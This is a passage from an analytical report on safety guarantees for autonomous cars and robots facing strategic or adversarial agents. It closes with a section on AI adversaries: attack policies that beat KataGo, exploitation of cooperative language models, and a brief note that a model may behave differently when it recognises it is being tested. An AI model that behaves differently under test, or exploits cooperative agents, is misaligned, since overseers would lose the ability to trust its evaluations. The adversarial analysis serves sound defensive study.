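| Time until all cars had crossed | 4.8 seconds | 9.6 seconds |

The game planner halved the crossing time and had collisions in 2 of 100 runs, under the 5% limit. This is weak evidence that the true rate is below 5%, since a system with a true rate of exactly 5% would have two or fewer collisions in 100 runs about 12% of the time. There were no collisions in 50 further trials with small robots.

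In all these tests, the game planner knew every vehicle's costs and computed every vehicle's policy. The proof applies to those policies taken together. A human driver may not follow the policy computed for them. The car would then be playing a best response to a policy the driver isn't following, and the 5% limit would no longer follow from the proof.

Suppose the risk is 2% when everyone follows the computed policies, but in a share d of encounters one driver doesn't, and half of those encounters end in a collision. The risk is then

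(1 − d) × 2% + d × 50%,

which exceeds 5% once d is above 6.25%. The driver doesn't need to be hostile. It is enough to have different costs from the ones the planner assumed, or to be following a different equilibrium.

### Planning for several intentions

A planner can also keep several possible drivers in mind. In *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023) give the other person a set of possible intentions θ, and give the car a probability b(θ) for each. The car minimises

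Σ b(θ) × J_car(car's plan for θ, other person's plan for θ),

with the restriction that all its plans must be identical until a branching time, when it expects to know the true intention. In the merging example, the car might accelerate gently for one second, then either merge ahead or drop back.

The car updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts at 50% for each intention and expects a yielding driver to slow by 1 metre per second within one second, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second. If the driver slows by exactly 1 metre per second, the probability that they are yielding rises to 88%.

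Peters and colleagues simulated a car meeting a jaywalking pedestrian and a car overtaking on a highway, from 70 starting positions and with five levels of noise in how the other person moved. They compared a contingency-game planner with planners that relied on a single prediction, either that the person would follow their most likely intention or that everyone would keep their current velocity. The single-prediction planners failed significantly more often. The contingency planner and a planner that assumed it would never learn the person's intention both failed in less than 1% of runs at every noise level, but the latter braked more and scored worse on the planning objective.

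A failure rate just under 1% could still be nearly ten times the limit in the crossing example. The simulation also favoured the planner, because the simulated people always had an intention on the car's list and followed the game's own solution for it. Unless somebody adds one to the list, the model has no strategic driver who slows briefly to look as if they are yielding, then speeds up once the car has committed.

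### Best responses from a learned predictor

More recent planners take their predictions from neural networks trained on large amounts of driving, which know nothing about the car's plans. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, use such a network as the starting point for a game. It proposes five possible paths for each nearby vehicle, and another program proposes 128 for the car. The planner then repeatedly adjusts a weight for each path,

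w_new = w_old × exp(c × R),

where R is higher for paths that make good progress and avoid the paths other vehicles are likely to take. After ten rounds the car follows its best path. The researchers call the method Bayesian iterative best response.

The factor c is a confidence between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the game or the original network has better predicted the driver's recent movements. If one path has a reward 3 higher than another, full confidence multiplies its relative weight by 20 in a single round, but a confidence of 0.2 multiplies it by only 1.8. When a driver ignores the car, the planner therefore relies more on the network's predictions. Adding this factor improved the scores for time to collision, especially in lane changes.

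The table compares the planner with one that chose from the same kinds of proposed paths without playing a game. Scores are out of 100 and combine safety, progress, comfort and rule-following.

| Test | Without the game | With the game |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changes, learned simulated drivers | 63.40 | 70.03 |
| Lane changes, rule-based simulated drivers | 84.07 | 81.17 |
| Randomly chosen driving, learned simulated drivers | 89.50 | 86.50 |

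The game improved results in lane changes among drivers controlled by another neural network, but made results slightly worse in the other two tests. A version that first discarded paths likely to hit vehicles moving at constant velocity scored 84.53 with the rule-based drivers, about the same as without the game. Distelzweig and colleagues consider the learned drivers more realistic and the first row therefore more relevant. But there were only 30 lane-change scenarios, and the benefit depended on how the simulated drivers responded. Nobody knows how the next real driver will respond.

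The game also made the car drive more aggressively. In another test, the first round of best responses raised the progress score from 47 to 87 but lowered the collision-avoidance score from 99.3 to 98.0. After ten rounds, the collision-avoidance score had risen to 98.9.

Evidence from real drivers remains scarce. In *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 400 publications on driving with several agents and found that most testing takes place in simulators or on fixed datasets. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) report that the drivers in popular simulators follow simple rules or replay recordings; replayed drivers can't give way to a merging car.

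Game models can also simulate traffic for testing. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (2016) used simulated drivers of this kind to compare two control programs and tune a controller. Such traffic has the advantage of reacting to the car. But if the planner and the traffic use the same game, a good result shows that the planner solves the game well and is little evidence that real drivers behave as the game assumes.

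### When players expect different equilibria

Suppose the car in the merging example plans for the equilibrium in which it goes first, and the driver expects the one in which the driver goes first. The car merges ahead and the driver keeps speed, which is the worst outcome for both, even though each action is a best response to the move expected from the other.

Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, tested this with cars one-tenth of normal size at a crossroads. Each car's controller solved a game 100 times a second. In the Nash version, the controller picked the joint action with the lowest value of

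F = everyone's speed and effort costs + one collision cost for each pair of cars.

The cost structure makes any action that minimises F an equilibrium. In the other version, each car is told whether it is the leader or the follower.

| Roles | What the physical cars did |
|---|---|
| Nash game, equal starting positions | Both stopped and stayed stopped |
| Nash game, one car closer | They crossed one after the other |
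| One leader, one follower | The leader went first |
| Two leaders | They collided |
| Two followers | Both stopped |

Each of the two leaders chose its action assuming that the other would respond as a follower. The researchers report that one car yielded in simulation, and they attribute the physical cars' crash to errors in estimating position and speed. However, their simulation results also give a minimum distance of 2.3 centimetres between the cars' centres, far less than the width of either car. Unless that figure is wrong, the simulated cars overlapped too, and the conflict in roles may explain the crash without any such errors.

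When a game has several equilibria, the usual solution is to let something outside the game pick one, as a traffic light does. A manufacturer could install the same tie-breaking rule in all its cars. This works only among drivers and cars that follow the same rule. If drivers at a merge disagree about who has priority, or cars from two companies both act as the leader, the rule doesn't settle who goes first.

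The car can also treat the choice of equilibrium as another unknown intention and make a contingency plan for each equilibrium. This suits a merge with a long slip road, where the car can watch the other driver for a second before committing. But if each waits for the other to reveal a choice, both may end up stopped, like the two followers.

### Drivers who don't fit the noise model

Noisy rationality is a reply to the objection that people aren't perfectly rational. It covers misjudgements reasonably well, since people make fewer mistakes when one option is much better than another. It doesn't cover a driver who is looking at a phone and hasn't seen the car, because that driver fails to yield however much is at stake.

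In the merging example with β = 5, the model predicts that 0.7% of drivers refuse to yield. If another 1% are distracted and never yield, the total is 1.7%. Suppose the merge is so tight that yielding is worth 3 more to the driver than refusing, instead of 1 more. The model then predicts that about three drivers in 10 million refuse, but the true figure is still about 1% because the distracted drivers still don't yield. The model therefore underestimates refusals by the largest factor in the most dangerous merges, where an accurate probability matters most for a chance constraint.

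The makers can add distracted drivers as a separate type with their own probability. They then have to find that probability by counting, and it may change if people pay less attention around cars that always brake for them. The makers could instead lower β for everyone, but a β low enough to match the distracted drivers in tight merges would make ordinary drivers look so erratic that the car would rarely merge.

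### Drivers who learn the planner

At an equilibrium, a road user who studies the car's policy gains nothing by changing their own. This is an advantage over a count of past behaviour, and the certified number in the crossing example did not have it.

The protection depends on the car having the right payoffs and playing a fixed policy. A planner that keeps re-solving the game doesn't quite play a fixed policy, because it responds to the other driver's actions. Kataria and colleagues tested their controllers against a car that held a constant speed and ignored everyone else. The game-playing car yielded in both the Nash and the leader versions, because the predicted penalty for a collision outweighed its role in the game. Yielding is the safe response, but a driver who discovers that the car will yield can go first every time by refusing to react.

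Drivers who meet the same fleet repeatedly can also influence its estimates. Suppose drivers on the main road always keep their speed when the car waits. The car then does better by merging ahead only if fewer than one driver in six refuses to yield. The fleet estimates this share from the last 20 merges at one slip road. If a group of commuters refuses to yield in four of them, the estimate is one in five, and the cars wait from then on.

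Each refusal lowered a commuter's payoff from −1 to −2. Each later encounter raises it by 1, so four encounters make up for the four refusals. The cars have also stopped merging ahead, so they collect no evidence that drivers would now yield. An equilibrium of the single merge does not capture this effect, because the commuters are playing a longer game in which their behaviour affects the cars' later policy.

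The makers could make the fleet harder to manipulate in two ways. They could model the game over many trips, which requires knowing how much commuters care about future trips and how far ahead they plan. They could also have the cars occasionally merge ahead to test whether people still refuse to yield, but each test carries some risk of a collision.

### The guarantee that remains

A game-theoretic planner can support a conditional guarantee:

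P(harm, given that others follow the response model) ≤ α.

Suppose the risk of harm is at most α when the model holds. If the model fails in a share δ of encounters, and a share h of those end in harm, the overall risk is at most α + δh. For example, let α be 0.1%, and suppose one encounter in 50 involves a driver who behaves in a way the model doesn't allow. If half of those encounters end in a crash, the bound is 1.1%. If the car can still brake in time in 99% of them, the bound is 0.12%.

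Better response models reduce δ, but developers can measure it only by observing real drivers, and it can change as those drivers adapt. The share h depends more on brakes, sensors and how much room the car keeps until it is clear whether the other driver will yield. A planner can limit h regardless of why the other driver fails to yield, for example by merging only while the car still has room to back out. Worst-case planning takes this approach further.

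## Guarantees that do not rely on predicting others

A worst-case guarantee holds for every behaviour in a stated set, without assigning probabilities to them. In the crossing example, the certified risk of 0.04% became wrong when more people began stepping out at a short gap. If the makers had instead proved that the car can avoid anyone who moves no faster than 2 metres per second, that guarantee would still hold however many people stepped out.

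Two weaker guarantees also don't require predicting how people will behave. One is that a car will never be at fault in a crash. The other is that its prediction regions will miss at a chosen rate in the long run, whatever people do.

### A game against a hostile opponent

Engineers often compute worst-case guarantees with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) present this method as a game between two players. One player steers the system away from a set of unsafe states, and the other tries to force it into them. In their example, the players are two aircraft, and a state is unsafe if the aircraft are less than five miles apart.

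For a car, let the margin be the distance to the nearest person minus the distance it must keep. The method assigns each state x a value V(x), the smallest margin that will occur from then on if both sides play perfectly. A computer finds V by working backwards in small time steps:

1. At the end of the period, V is the margin at that moment.
2. One step earlier, the computer considers each action a that the car could take and finds the opponent's most damaging reply b.
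3. It picks the action that leaves the car best off after that reply, and sets

V_now(x) = min(margin(x), max over a of min over b of V_next(state after a and b)).

4. It repeats this until it reaches the start of the period.

The car can stay safe from every state where V is positive, and the calculation also gives the action that keeps it safe. An ordinary planner can therefore drive while a second program, called a safety filter, takes over only when necessary. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) describes the ideal filter as one that lets the planner use every state from which safety is possible.

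The opponent in the game sees the car's action at every instant before replying. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) notes that this advantage makes the result conservative. The advantage also means that nothing a real opponent learns by studying the car, even for a year, can make the guarantee false, because the opponent in the game already knew at least as much.

The guarantee from Bansal and colleagues' method holds only if each player stays within assumed physical limits, such as how fast a pedestrian can move or how hard a car can brake.

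Computation is another obstacle. Like the two-layer driving planner described earlier, the standard method stores its values on a grid, and each extra variable multiplies the grid's size. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver fast enough to recompute V on the robot when there are only a few variables. A car could then update its limits when the road gets slippery. Recomputing V this way has not yet been compared with using precomputed sets on a robot whose surroundings change during a task.

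### What someone at the kerb can force

An invented example shows how much depends on the limits. A car approaches at a steady speed v, and a pedestrian stands 2 metres from its path. The car reacts after ρ = 0.5 seconds and then brakes at b = 6.9 m/s². The pedestrian needs τ seconds to step into its path.

If the car is far enough away when the pedestrian sets off, it can stop. If it is very close, its front will have passed before the pedestrian gets there. The car is safe at every distance only if these two ranges meet, which requires

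vρ + v²/(2b) ≤ vτ, or v ≤ 2b(τ − ρ).

| Fastest pedestrian the makers allow for | Time to reach the car's path | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 1.33 seconds | 41 km/h |
| 2 m/s | 1 second | 25 km/h |
| 3 m/s | 0.67 seconds | 8 km/h |
| 4 m/s | 0.5 seconds | The car can't pass |

If a carmaker assumes that pedestrians only walk, its safety guarantee doesn't cover a child who runs. But allowing for running means the car can't drive past anyone standing 2 metres from its path.

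A pedestrian can also hold up the car without stepping out. Suppose the makers allow for pedestrians moving at up to 2 m/s, and a pedestrian moves to within one metre of the car's path. The pedestrian could now reach the path within half a second, so the car has to wait. The pedestrian has taken no risk, and the guarantee still holds.

### The freezing robot problem

Once a robot's surroundings are complicated enough, as they may be in a crowd, a cautious planner judges every way forward to be unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, even though a usable path typically exists. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

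The planners they studied predicted each person's movement separately, with probabilities, rather than planning for the worst case. The further ahead such a planner looks, the less certain it is where anyone will be. Better predictions would reduce that uncertainty, but *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person would walk if it weren't there. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, so the robot goes around them, although they would have let it through. In one trial, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

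Worst-case planners face a harder version of this problem because they consider every physically possible movement. Suppose people stand in a square grid, one metre apart, and each can walk at up to 1.5 m/s in any direction. Within half a second, someone could reach any point on the floor. If people are faster than the robot, no policy can keep it away from someone determined to touch it. A designer could count contact as harm only while the robot is moving, but then the robot could always satisfy the guarantee by standing still.

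*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reports a simulation in which a robot had to travel down a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly moved through it at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, but the robot could shelter in a side pocket. Two of the three filters tested sent the robot back to the pocket every time the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but never reached its goal. A person could deliberately keep a robot in the pocket by walking up and down the hallway in the same way.

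Trautman's solution was to model how people make room for one another and for the robot. He tested it in 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during busy periods. At densities near one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored people's willingness to move aside was slower and behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one.

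But a model that predicts people will make room for the robot is a response model, so it has the same weaknesses as the driving models described earlier. If the robot heads for a gap that its model predicts two people will open, they can stop it by staying where they are.

### Assuming hostility for a few seconds

Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2020), in *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game*, propose a compromise modeled on defensive driving. A defensive driver allows for the possibility that someone nearby is briefly distracted, but doesn't expect them to drive dangerously for the whole trip. The planner therefore assumes that others are hostile for the first T_adv seconds of a 15-second plan and cooperative for the rest.

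It does this by changing the costs in a game. During the hostile phase, another driver's cost includes

(distance to the car)²,

so the driver tries to get closer. Afterwards, the driver instead pays a penalty for coming closer than a set distance. Both phases can also include costs for leaving the lane, driving at the wrong speed and making sharp movements. The planner solves the game with iLQGames, the fast approximate method described earlier.

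In one simulation, the car meets an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road. With T_adv at zero, the car hardly leaves its line, because the other driver is modelled as swerving if necessary. With T_adv at 5 seconds, the car moves slightly outwards. This movement delays any possible collision until the modelled driver has become cooperative, which reduces that driver's effort to cause one.

At a junction with a left-turning vehicle and a pedestrian, the car sped up and swerved right instead of left when it planned for just one second of hostility from them. A laptop solved each problem in under 0.75 seconds, but Chiu and colleagues didn't test the method on real vehicles.

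This compromise removes the proof of safety. The planner finds an approximate equilibrium with imaginary drivers, and real ones may be hostile for longer than those. The designer also has to choose T_adv. Chiu and colleagues suggest, for example, taking the largest value that changes the ordinary plan only a little. By that rule, a car would guard against less distraction in a narrow street, where evasive action changes the plan more, even if drivers there were just as distracted.

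The planner recomputes its plan as the car drives, so the hostile phase restarts with each new plan. This works well for a driver who looks at a phone for a few seconds, but less well for a patient adversary. With T_adv at 5 seconds, the planner does not account for a hostile plan that takes longer, such as surrounding the car with cones. The car may have no way out by the time the trap is five seconds from closing.

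### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway may have vehicles on every side, and it can do nothing if one of them drives into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car could avoid such positions only by staying in the car park. Working at Mobileye, a driving technology company, they proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car that follows them should never cause a crash, and should be careful enough to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

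One argument against statistical guarantees is that the distribution of events on the road depends on the car's own driving policy. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts the accident rate of one policy. A new policy might occasionally make an odd move that confuses human drivers, and the simulator could miss the resulting crashes because the old policy never made that move. Testing on real roads avoids this problem, but showing that a car causes fewer than one death per billion hours would take around 30 billion miles of driving. The makers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software.

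RSS instead turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. Drivers must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on right of way when someone else takes it. They must also be careful where they can't see far, and must avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another.

The rule about the car in front leads to a minimum following distance. It allows for the following sequence of events:

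1. The car in front, travelling at v_f, brakes at b_max or less, so it covers at least v_f²/(2b_max) before it stops.
2. The car behind, travelling at v_r, takes ρ seconds to respond. Until then it might even be accelerating at a, so it covers up to v_r ρ + ½aρ².
3. It is then travelling at v_r + aρ. It brakes at b_min or harder and stops within (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min).

The gap must make up the difference:

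d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and braking ranges from 4 to 8 m/s². The distance in metres is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4.

This is enough because the gap has to fall below d_min before the car can hit the one in front. When that happens, the car begins the response in the steps above, and the formula ensures that the response ends without contact. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for cars in a single lane with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

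RSS also avoids the heavy computation that reachability requires. The car calculates a separate limit on its acceleration for each neighbouring vehicle and obeys the strictest one. Adding another vehicle therefore adds one calculation instead of multiplying the size of a grid.

### Who chooses the assumptions

The proof covers only drivers who brake no harder than b_max. If the car in front can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap is 45.4 metres. If b_max is infinite, the gap is 65.4 metres, because the car in front could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say such caution would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

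They want regulators to set these values, since the values determine what a driver may assume about everyone else. When they wrote, the main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, covered hardware failures and software faults. They knew of no standard for judging whether a car that works as designed makes safe driving decisions.

*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a related approach that computes the regions other road users could reach, leaving out any behaviour for which the other person alone would be to blame. This makes the regions smaller, so the car can make progress, but the guarantee then doesn't cover what an adversary would do.

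### What happens when someone cuts in

Suppose a driver cuts in 10 metres ahead of the car in the example, also at 20 m/s. Half of the recorded cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars left a gap of less than 7.6 metres, so this gap isn't extreme. Under RSS, the driver has cut in recklessly and is responsible for any crash that follows.

The car must still avoid a crash if it can do so without endangering someone else, and its manoeuvre has to end at a safe distance. To follow the new car at 20 m/s, it needs a gap of 40.4 metres, so it has to fall back by 30.4 metres. Falling back delays it by about 1.5 seconds and leaves room for another driver to cut in. If this happens four times a minute, the car averages about 18 m/s in a lane moving at 20 m/s.

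Each driver who cuts in gains a place and loses almost nothing. The rules assign blame for crashes, so they don't blame these drivers, because no crash occurs.

An adversary can cause a crash as well as delay. If the driver who cut in immediately brakes at 8 m/s², the car has 25 metres left to stop after it reacts. It can barely stop in time if it also brakes at 8 m/s². If it can brake at only 4 m/s², it will hit the other car. This crash doesn't violate the RSS guarantee, because the car didn't cause it, but it still counts as a collision under a chance constraint.

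Clear rules about blame may still deter some adversaries. Someone who stages crashes for insurance money needs the other driver to be at fault. Video from the car and an agreed definition of a reckless cut-in would make that hard to claim. These measures would not deter someone who wants the car to crash regardless of who is blamed.

RSS is harder to exploit than a policy of always yielding. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow a car without priority to pull out at a junction even if this makes an approaching driver slow down, as long as that driver can stop in time. They consider this crucial in dense traffic. Human drivers can use the same rule to pull out in front of a car that follows RSS, and they can be more confident than usual that it will stop.

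### Adjusting the region after every outcome

Recalibrating between deployments updates a conformal prediction region once per round, so it can miss changes within a round. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) update the region after each outcome.

Let α be the share of misses that the designer will accept, and let α_t be the share that the method aims for in encounter t. A smaller α_t gives a wider region. After each encounter, the method sets

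α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the region missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With α at 10% and γ at 0.005, each miss lowers α_t by 0.45 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.05. Nine successes therefore cancel out one miss.

Over T encounters, the share of misses satisfies

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

α_t can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the region includes every possible outcome, so the next encounter can't be a miss and α_t rises again. If it goes above 1, the region is empty, so the next encounter must be a miss and α_t falls. The rises after successes and the falls after misses therefore have to balance in the long run. The argument uses no probabilities and holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an adversary who knows the method.

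Gibbs and Candès tried the method on the daily volatility of stock prices, with a target of 90% coverage. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the coverage of a version that kept α_t fixed fell below the target during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's coverage stayed close to the target when measured over periods of 500 trading days.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. The average can also take a long time to get close to its target. With 1,000 encounters, α and α₁ at 10% and γ at 0.005, the bound allows the share of misses to differ from 10% by up to 18.1 percentage points. With γ at 0.05, the difference is at most 1.9 points.

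Robots often plan over far fewer steps. Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2024), in *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, built the method into a controller for robots whose motion is subject to unknown noise. They guarantee that the average probability of safety over a planning horizon of H steps is at least 1 − α − (α + γ)/(Hγ), which is only 75% when α is 0.1, γ is 0.05 and H is 20.

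### Where an opponent puts the misses

A long-run average doesn't control when the misses happen. Suppose a car with γ = 0.005 has 1,000 encounters with drivers who know how its region works, such as the regulars at the depot gate. They behave predictably 900 times, then move outside the region 100 times in a row.

| Encounters | Misses | α_t at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 900 | 0 | 55% |
| 901 to 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

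The overall miss rate is exactly the guaranteed 10%, but the region misses in every one of the last 100 encounters. By encounter 900, the method's target miss rate is above 50%. If the method computes its region from recent errors, the region is even narrower, because the drivers' good behaviour has made those errors small.

The drivers can save their misses for the moments when a miss is most dangerous. Suppose 900 of the encounters take place at low speed, where a miss leads to a collision in 0.1% of cases, and 100 take place at high speed, where it does so in 5%. If the 100 misses are spread evenly, 10 of them happen at high speed, and the expected number of collisions is

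10 × 0.05 + 90 × 0.001 = 0.59.

If all 100 happen at high speed, the number of collisions is 5, which is more than eight times as high with the same coverage.

They can't do this at the start. With α_t at 10%, 23 misses in a row push α_t below zero. The region then includes everything, and a car that has to stay out of it can't move. A longer run of misses requires good behaviour beforehand. Drivers who would rather delay the car than hit it can stop causing misses after those 23, and the region will include everything for the next seven encounters.

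Raising the step size γ from 0.005 to 0.05 reduces the longest possible run of misses from 223 to 23. But it also means that only three misses, instead of 23, immobilise a car whose α_t is at 10%. Gibbs and Candès describe the choice of γ as a trade-off between adaptability and stability, and they used 0.005 because it gave fairly steady regions. Their data came from stock prices, which no one was manipulating to make the regions swing.

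### Steering a car that learns

A car could also learn its whole policy from experience. A common standard for such learning is regret, the difference between what the learner earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout:

regret = max over a of Σ u(a, o_t) − Σ u(a_t, o_t).

Here a_t and o_t are the learner's and the opponent's actions in round t, and u is the learner's payoff. A no-regret learner keeps its average regret per round close to zero in the long run, whatever the opponent does.

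Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) showed in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild conditions, an opponent can earn almost as much per round against a no-regret learner as it could by committing to a policy in advance. The opponent plays that policy, slightly adjusted so that the learner has only one best response, until the learner finds that response. The commuters at the slip road did much the same when they kept their speed until the cars learned to wait.

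Against some learners, the opponent can do even better by changing its behaviour partway through. Mean-based learners, which include several popular algorithms, nearly always choose the action with the best total so far. Deng and colleagues use a game like this one, with the opponent's payoff first in each cell:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
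| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the opponent commits to playing Bottom more than about half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, which makes the opponent lose 2. The opponent therefore gets about 0 per round by committing.

Suppose instead that the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. In the first half, the learner settles on Left, and its running total for Middle falls to −500. In the second half, Left soon looks bad. Middle is now the best action in every round, but its total only gets back to zero at the end. The total for Right has been zero all along, so the learner plays Right for nearly the whole second half. The opponent earns about 1,000, an average of about 1 per round.

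The learner's guarantee still holds, because no single action would have done much better over all 1,000 rounds. Like the drivers who saved up their misses, the opponent exploited a guarantee about the whole period by changing its behaviour partway through. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) reports that finding the best possible strategy against an online learner is computationally intractable, but this offers limited protection because the opponent in this game needed to change its action only once.

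Deng and colleagues identify cases in which the opponent can't get more than the value of commitment. In one, any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other. Most encounters on the road don't fit this case, since both sides lose in a crash. In another, the learner has only two actions, such as going or waiting.

A stronger learning standard, no-swap-regret, also prevents the extra gain. It compares the learner's results with what would have happened if it had replaced every use of one action with another. In the game above, playing Middle whenever it had played Right would have earned the learner about 500 more, so a no-swap-regret learner wouldn't keep playing Right. But at the slip road, even this learner would give way to drivers who always keep their speed, because waiting is its best response to them.

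## What can be guaranteed when the other agents are AI systems

AI agents can search for weaknesses in a learning car much faster than human drivers can. A person who wanted to mislead the car by behaving well 900 times and badly 100 times would need months, while software could try thousands of such plans in a simulator overnight. Copies of an agent can also share whatever one of them finds. Many agents may run the same model and fail in the same situation, and one update can change them all at once. Most of the evidence comes from games, negotiations and programming, not from roads.

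### Searching for weaknesses in Go

KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go, is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs to beat it. Each adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. It planned its moves by using KataGo's own neural network to predict the replies, whereas an ordinary Go program plans as if its opponent played the same way it does. The adversary therefore learned to beat one particular policy rather than to play Go well.

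The first adversary got KataGo to end the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that prevented this mistake, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained a second adversary against the corrected program, using 14% of KataGo's training compute. This adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game.

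The second adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 continuations before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet both adversaries lose to human amateurs. KataGo's record against strong players did not show that a weak player could beat it by studying it.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on positions from the ring attack. The adversary then won none of 50 games against a later version, even when that version examined only 32 continuations. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it began to win again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions and also put KataGo through nine rounds in which defender and adversary took turns improving.

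| KataGo version | Continuations per move | Newly trained adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no training against the ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023, some training against it | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, attacked with a different trick | 512 | 91% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |

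The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 continuations, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website. Wang and colleagues also think that much more training of this kind might make KataGo impractical to exploit. *Vision transformer*, another page on the site, reports that changing the type of neural network didn't remove the weakness and that five other Go programs have it too. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for software that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining cut successful attacks on one weak spot by 96%, but a new adversary then found another.

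If a car maker keeps its software secret, an attacker can't run it as Wang and colleagues ran KataGo. But a Go expert on their team learned the ring attack from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot that someone else ran. Go is also easier to defend than driving, because it has fixed rules and few legal moves. But most agents on a road gain nothing from a crash, whereas a Go opponent always gains when KataGo loses.

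Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a less artificial case, in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and could share their findings on a forum. They found 266 flaws with Claude Mythos Preview and 41 with Claude Opus 4.8. In the parts of the code that both groups searched, agents working alone found about as many flaws for the same amount of computing. Much of the danger therefore comes from being able to run many agents at once, whether or not they cooperate.

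### What a clean test record can support

Suppose that the makers of the car in the crossing example want 95% confidence that it causes harm in at most 0.1% of encounters. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of n encounters without harm would be

0.999ⁿ,

which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. About 3,000 clean encounters therefore support the claim, provided that they are independent draws from the population the car will meet.

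Suppose that an unusual arrangement of vehicles arises by chance once in 10,000 encounters, and that the car fails in half of those cases. The arrangement then causes a failure in one in 20,000 encounters, or 0.005%, which is well within the limit. In 3,000 tests, there is a 74% chance that the arrangement never arises and an 86% chance that it causes no failure. The makers would probably sell the car without knowing about the problem, and their claim would be true.

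An agent that can create the arrangement at will makes the car fail half the time, which is 500 times the 0.1% limit. If even one encounter in 500 involves such an agent, the average risk exceeds the limit.

More random testing helps little. With 30,000 encounters, the makers would have a 95% chance of seeing the arrangement at least once, but someone could create another that arises by chance only once in ten million encounters. Such arrangements may not be hard to find. An attacker with a copy of the software who simulates 100 random encounters a second would need about three minutes, on average, to find a failure that occurs once in 20,000 encounters, and a directed search like the one in Go could be faster.

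The makers can run the same search before they sell the car. If it finds nothing, they have evidence only about attackers who search no harder or more cleverly than they did. In Go, nine rounds of search produced a defender that usually beat every earlier adversary but still lost to a new one trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

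### Accommodating agents in negotiations

In laboratory games, people exploited cooperative machines, and AI agents can learn to do the same. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used ordinary reinforcement learning to train language models in three two-player games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent was trained to increase its own reward, and nobody told it to exploit others. The models began with some tendency to cooperate but became greedy in every game. The trained agents could then exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that cooperated too readily.

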